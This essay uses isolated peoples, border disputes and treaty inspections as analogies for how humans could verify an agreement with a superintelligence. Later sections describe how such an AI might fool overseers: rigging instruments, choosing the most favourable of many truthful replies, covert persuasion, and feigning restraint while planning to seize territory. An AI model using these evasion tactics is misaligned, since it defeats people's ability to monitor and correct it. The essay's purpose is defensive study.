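The inhabitants of North Sentinel, an island of about 60 square kilometres in the Andaman archipelago, know very little about the state that keeps others away from them, whereas the two armies at the Korean border can watch each other. India protects the island under a 1956 regulation, and the authorities patrol the reserve, which extends 5 km out to sea. Census officials counted 15 people from a distance in 2011, but other estimates range from about 50 to 200.

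The people of North Sentinel Island have good reason to avoid visitors. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took six of them to Port Blair, the colonial capital. All six fell ill. The two adults died, and he sent the four children home with presents. The children may have carried an infection back with them. The Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, numbered several thousand when the British settled there in 1858. Disease killed most of them, and only about 50 people identify as Great Andamanese today. Indian officials left coconuts and other gifts on North Sentinel's beaches from the late 1960s, but ended these visits in the 1990s, partly because they feared spreading disease.

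People and objects from outside still reach the island. In 1981 a cargo ship, the *Primrose*, ran aground on the reef, and the islanders later took iron from the wreck to make tools and weapons. In 2006 they killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore. John Allen Chau, an American missionary, paid fishermen to take him there in 2018, and the islanders killed him too. In March 2025 another American landed for a few minutes and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, and the police arrested him.

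Any of these visitors could have brought influenza or measles. No epidemic on the island is known, but one might well go unnoticed, because officials stay away to avoid causing one and so can't check how well this rule has protected the islanders. Similarly, if an agreement kept an AI from observing people, the AI might not notice that its factories were making them ill.

### Isolated groups in Brazil

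Until the 1980s, Brazilian officials tried to befriend isolated groups in the Amazon, usually with gifts, and persuade them to settle. The results were often disastrous. Officials contacted the Panará in 1973, as a new road approached their land, and within about two years disease had reduced them from several hundred people to 79.

In 1987 Funai, the government's agency for Indigenous peoples, adopted the opposite policy. Its staff now try to keep outsiders away, and they use footprints, abandoned shelters and aerial photographs to work out where a group lives. They make contact only in an emergency or if the group seeks it. Funai lists 114 reports of isolated groups and, by the count it has used for several years, has confirmed that 28 exist.

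In October 2025, Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, published a larger count of 196 groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. The total includes groups that officials have not confirmed. The organisation judged that logging threatened about 65% of the groups and mining about 40%, and warned that half could disappear within ten years if governments did not act. This forecast supports its own campaign for government action, and nobody can check it against actual deaths because outsiders do not visit these groups.

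Researchers have better measurements from neighbouring peoples who do have contact. Illegal gold miners use mercury, which gets into rivers and then into fish. A team led by Fiocruz, Brazil's public health institute, tested hair from nearly 300 Yanomami in nine villages and reported in 2024 that every sample contained mercury. In 84% of samples the level was at least 2 micrograms per gram, at which the researchers recommended closer attention to people's health. An isolated group that eats fish from the same rivers would presumably take in mercury too, even if no miner ever entered its territory.

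The evidence on game animals is thinner. The Awá, a people in the eastern Amazon with some members still isolated, say that loggers and the noise of a nearby railway drive animals away. This is testimony rather than a count of animals, but hunters are well placed to notice such a change. A group that loses its game may have to move towards the people it was avoiding.

Keeping outsiders out seems to help. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that Funai staff estimate the isolated people of the Massaco territory, near Bolivia, have at least doubled in number since the early 1990s, to between 200 and 250. The newspaper's photographs came from an automatic camera near where Funai leaves metal tools. The agency does this so that people won't look for tools at farms and logging camps, where they could catch a disease or get shot. Funai has avoided contact with this group for decades, but its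 gifts affect what people cut wood with and where they walk.

### The Marubo and satellite internet

The Marubo, about 2,000 people in the Javari Valley in western Brazil, have dealt with outsiders for generations, but many of their villages are several days' travel from a town. In 2023 they began to receive Starlink antennas, which an American donor had bought for them at the request of some of their leaders.

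In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported on the first nine months. People could now call for help after a snakebite, and relatives in distant villages could talk to each other. But some complained that teenagers stared at their phones, that people had come across scams and rumours online, and that some people no longer wanted to hunt or make things. In response, leaders had limited the connection to two hours in the morning and five in the evening, with no limit on Sundays.

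One leader also told the newspaper that he was worried about young men sharing pornography. More than a hundred websites turned his remark into a story that the tribe was addicted to pornography. Enoque Marubo, who had helped to bring in the antennas, called the claim baseless, and the *Times* reported in a second article that it was false. In May 2025 the community sued the *Times*, Yahoo and TMZ for defamation in a Los Angeles court, saying the original article had portrayed the Marubo as unable to handle the internet. The *Times* called its article sensitive and nuanced and said it would defend itself.

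The first article is evidence that people quickly started using the connection and disagreed about the results. It can't separate the antennas' effects from changes already under way, and most of the complaints about teenagers would be familiar in any city. The limit on hours is more relevant to the islanders, because the Marubo set it themselves and could change it, although SpaceX still ran the satellites. The headlines also harmed the Marubo, who could use the connection to read what strangers were saying about them but had little power to correct it.

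### What a much stronger neighbour changes

These cases show that particular routes exist. The six deaths on the Imjin prove that water released from a dam can kill people across a fortified border. But the cases are poor evidence of how often this happens. Journalists write about the year when campers drowned and seldom about the years when a release harmed no one, so counting news reports would exaggerate the danger. For isolated peoples, such a count would probably understate it, since a whole village could die of measles without anyone outside hearing of it. Neither kind of case has a comparison group, so the strength of most of these effects is unknown.

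The two kinds of case also differ in whether each side can put pressure on the other. South Korea could respond to balloons with loudspeakers, and when it switched the loudspeakers off in June 2025, the North had a reason to follow. The Sentinelese can shoot at a helicopter but can't put pressure on the Indian government. They depend on India to keep enforcing its own no-contact rule, much as people living beside a superintelligence would depend on the AI to keep following its own rules. Such protection can weaken without any attack. In Brazil, some isolated groups live on land that Funai protects only by temporary orders, and one of these, for the Jacareúba-Katawixi territory, lapsed in December 2021.

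Officials, judges, campaigners and other Indigenous people within the stronger society argue on behalf of isolated peoples, and a government that lets miners onto their land may lose a court case or an election. A single superintelligence might face no such opposition from within. Several competing AIs might restrain one another, but their rivalry could equally give each a reason to try to win over the islanders.

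A superintelligence would probably avoid accidents better than these states do. It could not infect anyone with a cold, could predict a flood days ahead, and might control its machines far more tightly than Brazil controls its miners. Much of the incidental harm in these cases came from neglect or from people breaking the stronger side's rules, and an AI that cared about the inhabitants could prevent most of it. But the same abilities would also make deliberate influence harder to recognise.

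## What an agreement would have to cover, and how each part could be checked

An agreement with a superintelligence that only kept machines out of the territory would leave a gap like the one in 2018, when South Korean teams inspected the North's guard posts but had no right to inspect the dam upstream. The agreement would also need a term for each channel that stays open, and one for what happens to the inhabitants, because influence may reach them by a route nobody thought to list.

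| Term | What it would limit on the island | What inspectors could measure | What would escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Machines, installations and agents within 200 km | Ships, buildings, heat, computing equipment | Ordinary equipment with a second use; people who act for the AI |
| Signals | Number of conversations, amount of data, hours of connection | Traffic on the cable; radio transmissions and where they come from | What the permitted messages do to their readers |
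| Goods | Types, quantities and the AI's share of each essential supply | Weights, counts, laboratory tests, both sides' customs records | Slow effects of a product |
| Resource flows | Changes in the river, sunlight, air and temperature | Gauges, light meters, thermometers | Slow changes that look like natural variation |
| Infrastructure | Who can stop, alter or observe a shared system | Where the controls are; when software changes; what fails in a trial disconnection | Functions hidden in software that the islanders don't understand |
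| Effects on people | Growth in dependence; drift in opinions, habits and skills | Trial cut-offs; surveys of exposed and unexposed people | Influence on a few important people; changes that reach both groups |

Some of these terms are easier to check if they don't depend on the AI's motives. Suppose the agreement lets the AI lower the river for routine maintenance. The islanders would then have to work out why the river fell each time, as people downstream on the Indus and the Imjin have tried to do. If the agreement instead sets a minimum flow of 40 cubic metres a second during the sowing season, the islanders can use a gauge to check whether the AI has broken it. They could go further and move the dam's control room onto the island, so that the AI would no longer control the gates.

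### Looking for machines

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has some of the most generous inspection rights of any treaty. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests south of 60°S. Members that do substantial research there may inspect any station without warning and see all of it. In CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, William Muntean counts 60 inspections between 1961 and early 2024. He led an American inspection in 2020, and his team gave three stations about 36 hours' notice as a courtesy, including one that China was still building. They found no weapons or military equipment. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which the treaty allows if they support peaceful work.

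Members have not always used these rights. The ATCM's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), which three governments wrote for the treaty members' annual meeting, mentions the cost of inspections, the shortage of ships and aircraft, and the need for inspectors who speak the station's language. It also discusses a list of stations that nobody had inspected since the treaty's environmental protocol took effect in 1998. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*, an Australian team's visit to Molodezhnaya, once the Soviet Union's largest Antarctic station, was the first inspection on the ground there since 1983.

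Members must also report their expeditions and military equipment in advance. Muntean found that only 10 of the 29 voting members had filed their annual report in each of the previous ten years, and that China had filed none between 2017 and 2022. The treaty has a secretariat but no body to oversee how members carry it out, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Antarctic Treaty*.

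Inspectors in Antarctica also have trouble with equipment that has both civilian and military uses, such as satellite ground stations. They can see the antenna but not all the data that passes through it. The islanders would have this problem with almost every computer, since a machine that forecasts the weather might also run part of the AI. A ban on computers "for the AI's use" would be very hard to check. A limit on the total computing power at any one site would be easier to check, because large computers need a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

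Egypt and Israel have a much stricter routine in the Sinai. From 1976, American civilians watched two mountain passes there, using ground sensors that detected vehicles and people on foot. Since 1982 the Multinational Force and Observers, a separate organisation, has monitored compliance with the limits on troops and tanks in the two countries' peace treaty. Its observers check each zone at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either side asks. The two governments have sometimes agreed to exceed the limits, for instance when Egypt wanted more troops to fight militants, so the system has survived unforeseen changes.

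The observers monitor soldiers but not trade. In April 2012, Egypt's state gas companies cancelled a contract that had once supplied about 40% of Israel's natural gas. Saboteurs had repeatedly blown up the pipeline in the Sinai, and the companies said that Israel's supplier had not paid them. Israel had to burn more expensive fuels, and the troop limits did not cover the cancellation.

Egypt and Israel could also rely on a third country that both trusted to some extent. The islanders would have to do the inspections themselves, or find another AI with reasons of its own to report honestly.

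### Counting signals and goods

Most governments already monitor the radio spectrum, mainly to find transmitters that interfere with licensed ones. Engineers can measure a signal's frequency, strength and timing, and locate its transmitter, without decoding it. To locate the transmitter, two or more stations measure the direction the signal comes from. The transmitter is where the lines drawn in those directions cross.

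In 2024 several European countries complained of interference with their satellites. In one incident, viewers of a children's television channel saw Russian propaganda videos instead. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio, asked Russia to stop interference that appeared to come from its territory, but the ITU has no power to make a country comply. Radio monitoring can't measure traffic inside an optical cable. An agreement would have to require every permitted connection to come ashore at a few known places, where the islanders could install their own meters.

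For goods, investigators can compare the exporter's records with the importer's. When Hong Kong ships a cargo to mainland China, Hong Kong records an export and China records an import. The figures never match exactly, because import values usually include freight and insurance and some ships arrive the following year. But a pattern in the mismatch can reveal cheating. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei (2004) compared these records product by product and found that more imports were missing from China's records where Chinese taxes were higher. Evasion was about 3% higher for each additional percentage point of tax.

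This works because exporters and importers file their declarations separately and have different reasons to lie. If the AI supplied the software for both the island's customs office and its own warehouse, the two sets of records could match even if both were false, so the islanders would have to open and weigh some of the crates themselves.

### Why volume is easier to check than content

An engineer can measure the traffic on a cable without reading it, just as a customs officer can weigh a crate of pills without knowing any chemistry. Both sides can take their own measurements and compare them. Checking content is harder because the islanders would have to predict how it will affect the people who receive it, which depends on what those people already believe, what they are about to decide and whom they will tell.

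The islanders could partly avoid this difficulty for medicines by running their own trials. If 3,000 people take a new drug and none has a serious reaction, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, even if nobody on the island knows how the drug works. But they would learn little about harm that takes twenty years to appear.

Messages are harder to test. Readers' judgement is a poor guide, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. In conversations with Wei Dai, Paul Christiano suggested having automated systems read each message first and warn the recipient about its likely effect. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker drafts many messages and sends the one most likely to mislead Christiano, a defender with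 the same ability would make the same prediction and could flag the message.

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues contains a small example of this symmetry. They used one AI model to judge whether another model's remarks about basic income fitted naturally into the conversation, and to remove closing paragraphs that seemed forced. A defender could use the same judgement to identify remarks that did not fit.

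Christiano's argument is about equally capable parties, but the islanders would be much less capable than the superintelligence. To read its messages, they would need an AI nearly as capable as it is, and they would then have to trust that AI instead.

Dai doubted that even an equally capable filter would be enough. He imagined an attacker leading someone to a particular false conclusion through ordinary-looking conversations about ethics. Neither the person nor their AI may be able to find the error, because nobody has worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth. A filter that learned what each person would naturally say and flagged anything unusual could also flag people who had changed their minds. Dai feared that people would then avoid saying anything their friends' filters might reject, so that moral progress would depend more on what the filters predicted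 than on human thought. If the filters were bad, people might be unable to fix them, since they couldn't tell an honest proposal for a better filter from an attack on the current one.

Christiano replied that a filter should judge a message by its likely effects, not by a guess about whether its sender is honest. A single misleading message might be chance, but if the errors repeatedly favoured the same conclusion, the filter could learn to predict them. Suppose the AI drafts 100 truthful replies to each question about the fishing treaty and sends the one that most favours its own position. Each reply would pass inspection. But if the islanders could produce 100 comparable drafts for each question, they would notice that the AI had sent the most favourable one ten times in a row. An impartial sender would do that by chance about once in 10²⁰ tries.

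But the islanders don't have the other 99 drafts, and to reconstruct them they would need to know most of what the AI knows. Christiano accepted that a defender may not be able to tell a selected argument from a good one when the right answer depends on facts that only other people know. People living alongside a superintelligence would be in that position most of the time. Christiano thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not especially hard in principle.

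His other suggestions don't require the islanders to understand as much. People could ignore unsolicited messages, and senders could put down a deposit that they lose if the recipient later turns out to have been misled. Even if the islanders caught only a few attempts, the losses could discourage the rest. Against a superintelligence, the deposit would have to be something that it valued and that the islanders could keep.

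The islanders could also give a simpler AI, which they understood well, the narrower job of rejecting any message that did not fit a fixed form, such as a table of wind speeds or the formula for a drug. They could then score the forecasts they received against the actual weather. A good record would not rule out a false storm warning on the day of a referendum, but it would make one easier to notice afterwards. Advice about what is worth wanting cannot be scored this way, so a cautious agreement might exclude it from the data link.

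Velez and colleagues propose that outside auditors send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in its answers. Auditors would not need to know the right answer to notice that its replies about, say, universal basic income had shifted since last month. This could catch a change in an AI that started out neutral, but not an AI that had leaned the same way from the beginning or one that recognised the auditors.

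### Caps on throughput

Volume is easier to measure, so an agreement might cap it. In one experiment, limiting an AI to human speed and message length reduced its effect but left it as persuasive as coached champion debaters. The experiment also shows that capping the total number of words could backfire.

In the experiment, the unrestricted AI used about 1,900 words in an average conversation and moved people about 13.8 points. The slowed AI used about 350 words and moved them about 9.7 points. If the islanders let the AI send ten million words a month, it could hold about 5,200 long conversations or 28,000 short ones. The short ones would produce nearly four times as much persuasion in total. This assumes that each conversation is with a different person and that these people don't influence one another.

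A better cap would limit how many people the AI may talk to, how often, and for how long each time. If each islander could have one short conversation a month, the AI could not repeat an argument every evening. The cap would also limit useful conversations, and a patient in an emergency would quickly use up the allowance.

The islanders could instead allow messages in one direction only. Engineers already build devices called data diodes, which let data pass one way and physically block it the other way. The AI could then publish medical papers on the island without learning through the link how anyone had reacted, and everyone would see the same text. That would make the AI more like a broadcaster, and researchers on the island could study its messages as others have studied foreign radio. The AI would still choose what to publish, and it might learn about the islanders' reactions by other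 means, such as what they bought from it.

### Testing dependence with a trial cut-off

Checks on messages and goods may miss some influence, so the islanders also need to measure the AI's effects. They can test how much they depend on the AI, without understanding how it works, by switching off something it supplies and comparing how they fare with and without it.

Electricity companies have done this on the scale of whole countries. In April 2023, while Lithuania's grid was still linked to Russia's, its operator disconnected it from all its neighbours' synchronised grids for about ten hours to show that it could run alone. In February 2025, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia left the Russian system permanently. They ran on their own for about a day and then joined the grid of continental Europe.

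Ukraine's experience shows why early preparation matters. In the first hours of 24 February 2022, its grid operator disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grids for a planned three-day test. Russia invaded that same morning, and Ukraine never reconnected to them. Its grid ran on its own for about three weeks, until it joined the European grid.

A cut-off has to last longer than the island's reserves. If the pharmacies hold 60 days of insulin, stopping imports for 30 days won't show whether anyone on the island can make more. The islanders should also test in winter, when they use the most electricity, and stop several supplies together, because a drug factory may need the AI's power cable. Nobody has to go without medicine, because the council could lock the imported stock in a warehouse and record whether doctors had to open it.

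Skills need testing too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, although the patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. If the island's doctors worked without the data link for one week in ten, a similar comparison could show whether they were losing skills early enough to retrain them.

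The test can't show what the AI would do in a real dispute, when the AI might add a threat or a tempting offer to the loss of supply. If the islanders announced the test a year ahead, they could also prepare for it, and the result would overstate how well they'd cope without warning. They also have to be willing to repeat the test. After ten quiet years, a council may see little reason to inconvenience everyone for a week.

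### Measuring drift with an unexposed group

A cut-off can show that people can live without the AI, but not whether the AI has changed what they want. To check that, the islanders need a comparison group that does not use the data link.

The size of the group depends on how small a change they hope to detect. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

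n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. To detect a shift of 0.36 SD, like the one from the single open conversation about basic income, a study would need about 120 people in each group. To detect the 0.034 SD from the covert argument, it would need about 13,600. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, an effect about ten times smaller takes more than a hundred times as many people.

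Measuring what people think before the exposure reduces the required sample, because researchers can then adjust for differences that were already there. The sample size is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between earlier and later answers.

| Correlation with earlier answers (ρ) | People needed per group to detect 0.034 SD |
|---|---|
| 0 (no earlier survey) | 13,600 |
| 0.5 | 10,200 |
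| 0.7 | 6,900 |
| 0.9 | 2,600 |

Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials and found an average of 0.50, which reduces the required sample by a quarter. Several earlier surveys reduce it more than one does. Velez and colleagues had six earlier measures of each person's view on basic income, and their precision suggests that these and their other background data cut the required sample by a factor of four or five, to around 3,000 per group. Still, a study as precise as theirs would detect a true effect of 0.034 SD only about half the time by the usual standard. Repeating the survey after exposure also helps, because it averages out passing moods. McKenzie (2012) makes a similar argument in *Beyond baseline and follow-up* for noisy measures such as household income.

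The correlations in the medical trials weakened over time. A survey taken before the cable arrived would therefore be very useful in the first year but much less useful after twenty, when the slow changes that most concern the islanders might appear. People born after the connection would have no earlier answers to compare with.

Contact between the groups causes a more serious problem, which researchers call contamination. In *Contamination in trials*, Torgerson (2001) gives the example of a diet study in which people in the comparison group hear about the experimental diet and may try it. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers mental-health trials, found that typically about one in eight people in the comparison group had received the treatment. If one in eight islanders in the unexposed group used the data link, a true difference of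 0.034 SD would shrink to about 0.030, and the study would need 17,700 people per group to detect it.

A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the same point about medical studies. On the island, the bias could be large. Suppose the AI has shifted its users' opinions by 0.4 SD, and neighbours who don't use it have picked up three-quarters of that shift from conversations, songs and schoolteachers. The survey would show a difference of only 0.1 SD.

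The islanders could reduce contact by keeping whole villages unconnected. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* says that assigning groups instead of individuals requires more people and increases the risk of bias. More people are needed because those in the same village tend to resemble one another, so each extra villager adds less information. If villages have 500 people and 1% of the variation in opinion lies between villages, the sample must be six times as large as it would be if individuals were assigned. Detecting 0.034 SD without earlier surveys would then take 163 villages in each group, and the groups together would include about a sixth of the island's population.

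Some villages would have to stay unconnected while their neighbours were connected. The council could make this fairer by connecting villages in random order over ten years, with those still waiting as the comparison group. The comparison would end when the last village joined. To keep it going, some villages would have to stay unconnected permanently, and people who volunteered for that would probably already differ from everyone else.

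These surveys measure averages, so the islanders would need separate rules for officials, such as requiring them to publish all their messages with the AI. The islanders also can't tell from a survey whether a change is bad. People might, for example, have abandoned an old prejudice because the AI gave them good reasons to.

### A closed, metered or open boundary

The islanders could use these checks whether they close the boundary to all messages and trade, allow a limited, metered amount of both, or leave it open while regularly proving that they can do without the AI.

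A closed boundary is the easiest rule to check, because any cable, cargo or transmission breaks it, whatever the content. It would stop most of the persuasion and all of the dependence on trade. The islanders would still need terms for the river, the sunlight and the air. They would also still know that the AI was there, and might act on that knowledge.

Keeping the boundary closed could do great harm. If the AI's medicines would prevent 500 deaths a year on the island, a council that kept the boundary closed for 20 years would have let 10,000 people die to avoid an influence that might have been harmless. It would also give up knowledge that could make the island safer, such as earlier warning of an epidemic or a better way to store food.

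Some inhabitants would not accept this. South Korea has had to police its own citizens to stop them from sending balloons across the Korean border, and people with a sick child would have a much stronger motive than the balloon launchers. The council could let people leave for places where the AI operates, but anyone who returned would bring its influence with them, and banning their return would divide families. A government that searched homes for receivers might also damage people's freedom more than the AI's messages would have.

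With a metered boundary, the islanders would let through what they could check. They might accept the formula for a drug and make it themselves, so that they didn't depend on outsiders for the supply. They could publish every message and wait a month before acting on it. But metering needs honest customs officers and constant work, and there would always be a good argument for one more exception. Urgent medical advice would be the hardest to refuse, because a month's delay would make it useless.

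The most generous option is an open boundary, where anyone may buy from the AI or talk to it as long as the island passes trial cut-offs that show it can manage without the AI. The AI would then gain little by threatening to stop supplies. The islanders would have to pay for idle power stations and expensive local medicines, much as countries pay for armies they hope not to use.

Its weakness is that islanders who are able to disconnect may not want to. After years of friendly conversation, they might vote to stop the tests. In the persuasion trials, most of the effect had faded within five to ten months, so the council could close the data link for several months before any vote on the agreement. That might remove much of the effect of recent arguments, if people recover from a superintelligence's persuasion as they did from the chatbots'. It would do little about habits formed since childhood.

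Different channels can have different arrangements. The evidence favours an open boundary with trial cut-offs for most goods and for electricity, since people can measure their dependence on these and build alternatives. It is better to meter conversation and software, because the islanders can count them but can't reliably judge them. The islanders need physical control of the river gates, since they can't cut off water to the fields as a trial.

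### Instruments supplied by the AI

An AI might offer to supply better meters, filters and survey software than people could make. If the islanders accepted, they would be relying on the AI's own account of its conduct. A mild version of this happens in Antarctica, where some countries fill in the inspection checklist for their own stations beforehand. This saves time, but Norway said in the ATCM's discussion that what inspectors find on the spot is more interesting.

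The islanders could take some of the AI's instruments apart. Suppose it delivers 100 instruments and has rigged 10 of them. If the islanders dismantle 20 at random, they have about a 90% chance of opening at least one of the rigged ones. But they also have to recognise the fault, and a superintelligence might build a fault they couldn't detect.

Simple instruments that people already understand are safer for this reason. A painted post in the river shows the water level, and an old-fashioned scale can weigh a crate. These are less precise than anything the AI would offer, but precise enough to detect a flood or a missing shipment. The islanders would have no equally simple instrument for checking what a message means. They might use an AI that people had built and studied before the superintelligence existed, and keep it off the data link except when it was reading messages. This older AI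 would become less suitable each year as the outside AI improved.

### Restraint that people can see

An AI that wanted to be trusted could go beyond promises and accept a restriction that would make a hostile AI give up more than it was willing to. But a patient hostile AI can give up a great deal.

Suppose such an AI expects to gain 1,000 by seizing the island in 50 years, and values gains and losses 1% less for each year they lie in the future. The gain is then worth about 605 to it today. If it gives up 5 a year by restraining itself, the total over 50 years, discounted the same way, is about 200, so pretending would be worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile only if the AI had to give up more than about 15 a year. The islanders have no way of knowing any of these numbers, and an AI could easily exaggerate how much it was giving up.

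The islanders can judge some concessions without knowing how much the AI gives up by making them, because these protect the islanders even if the AI is insincere. The AI could hand over the dam's control room, fill a warehouse on the island with two years of medicine, or help the islanders build a factory that competes with its own. It could also let them run trial cut-offs whenever they liked, without raising its prices afterwards. All of these would reduce what the AI could gain from a later threat, and the islanders could confirm most of them by visiting a building or turning off a switch.

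Sunlight is one of the few cases where people could also estimate how much an AI would give up by restraining itself. In a simple design, an AI that kept a clear band in its Dyson swarm would lose about 0.7% of the Sun's light, and anyone with a light meter could tell whether the band was clear. But the AI would start to lose that light only once the swarm was large enough to block the Sun, and by then people could do very little if the AI closed the band.
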